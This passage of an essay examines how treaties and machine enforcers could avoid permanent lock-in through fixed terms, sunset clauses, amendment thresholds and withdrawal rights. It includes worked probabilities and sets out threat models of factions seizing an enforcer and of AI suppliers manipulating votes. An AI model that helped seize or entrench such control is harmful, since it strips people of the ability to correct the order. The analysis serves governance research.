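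An order that doesn't reach everywhere can fail even if every member stays loyal. But Karnofsky points out that societies have to keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it, because accepting it once may be enough. If the world had a 0.1 percent chance each year of entering a permanent order, it would have a 63 percent chance of entering one within a thousand years.

### Firm without being final

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes. An enforcer could then stop coups and breaches while still accepting lawful reform. Treaty designers can allow such reform in several ways, but each also gives someone a way to escape the treaty or take control of it.

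**Fixed terms.** States often don't know at first who will gain most from a treaty. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modelled agreements whose parties find this out by experience and can then renegotiate. Suppose two states each get 35 a year without a treaty. A treaty would create 100 a year, but it will give one of them 80 and the other 20, and nobody can predict which. Neither will risk ending up worse off than it would be without a treaty, so both reject a permanent one. If the treaty runs for n years and they then agree on an equal split, the loser's average, with δ at 0.9, is

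20(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 50 × 0.9ⁿ,

which stays above 35 for terms of up to six years.

The declining state in the earlier example needed a guarantee of at least fourteen years. No fixed term could satisfy both needs in a single treaty. A known end date can also cause cooperation to unravel, as in any game with a known last round.

**Sunset clauses.** Under a sunset clause, a treaty lapses unless the parties renew it. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) recommends such clauses for major new laws and institutions, because AGI could make commitments binding forever. It quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". It cites Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, as a success. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United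 States to join, and started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

If AIs thought a hundred times faster than people, they would do 1,900 years' worth of human thinking in Jefferson's 19 years. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation. But a state could make the law expire early by running useless computations.

Expected reviews also weaken the treaty before they happen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with δ at 0.9, detection can take up to ten years and still deter cheating. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the states won't renew the treaty, that limit falls to five years. A temporary treaty can become permanent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Koremenos uses as a case study of the model, took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

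**Amendment thresholds.** A high threshold for amendments makes the rules harder to hijack but also harder to correct. Suppose five powers vote on changes once a year. Each has an 80 percent chance of supporting a badly needed reform, and a 10 percent chance in any year of being controlled by a faction that wants to seize the enforcer. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

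| Votes needed | Chance that the reform passes | Chance of a takeover in a given year | Chance of a takeover within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% | 58% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Even a low yearly risk becomes serious if the order lasts long enough. The independence assumption matters even more. If all five governments relied on AI from one company, its staff might be able to manipulate every vote. The parties could require two votes several years apart, which would give them time to discover a plot but would also delay urgent corrections.

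Some constitutions put certain rules beyond amendment, sometimes only for a set period. The US Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

**Withdrawal rights.** States may be more willing to join a treaty that they can leave. But a state could prepare for a breakout by legal means and then give notice. If the notice period is six months and its rivals need two years to rearm, it gains a head start of a year and a half. To prevent this, the notice period has to be at least as long as rivals need to rearm, and AI could change that time after states have signed.

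Leaving is harder still if a machine holds everyone's weapons. The machine would have to return them to all the parties at once, so that no party could rearm first and attack the others. Any party could then end the whole order by asking to leave. If the machine didn't return the weapons, the parties would have no real right to withdraw.

An enforcer with a narrower job would have fewer rules that could go out of date. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that a dominant institution could survive by controlling only the most destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel. A treaty enforcer might likewise prevent only armed attacks and leave the rest to ordinary politics, although even this could protect rulers from revolt.

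A country might also come to dominate the others without attacking them. MacAskill points out that the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed the solar system's resources first could outgrow everyone else. An enforcer that prevented only violence would then defend that claim. The parties could add limits on taking resources in space, but each new limit would give the enforcer more to control.

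MacAskill calls a related difficulty the lock-in paradox: people may need to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse and more thorough lock-in. Hanson replies that any central power able to restrain competition could itself lock in the world's values. *All Watched Over* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI, that centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future. If rulers can turn ten secure years into twenty, limits on an enforcer's power would have to apply from the day the enforcer is switched on.
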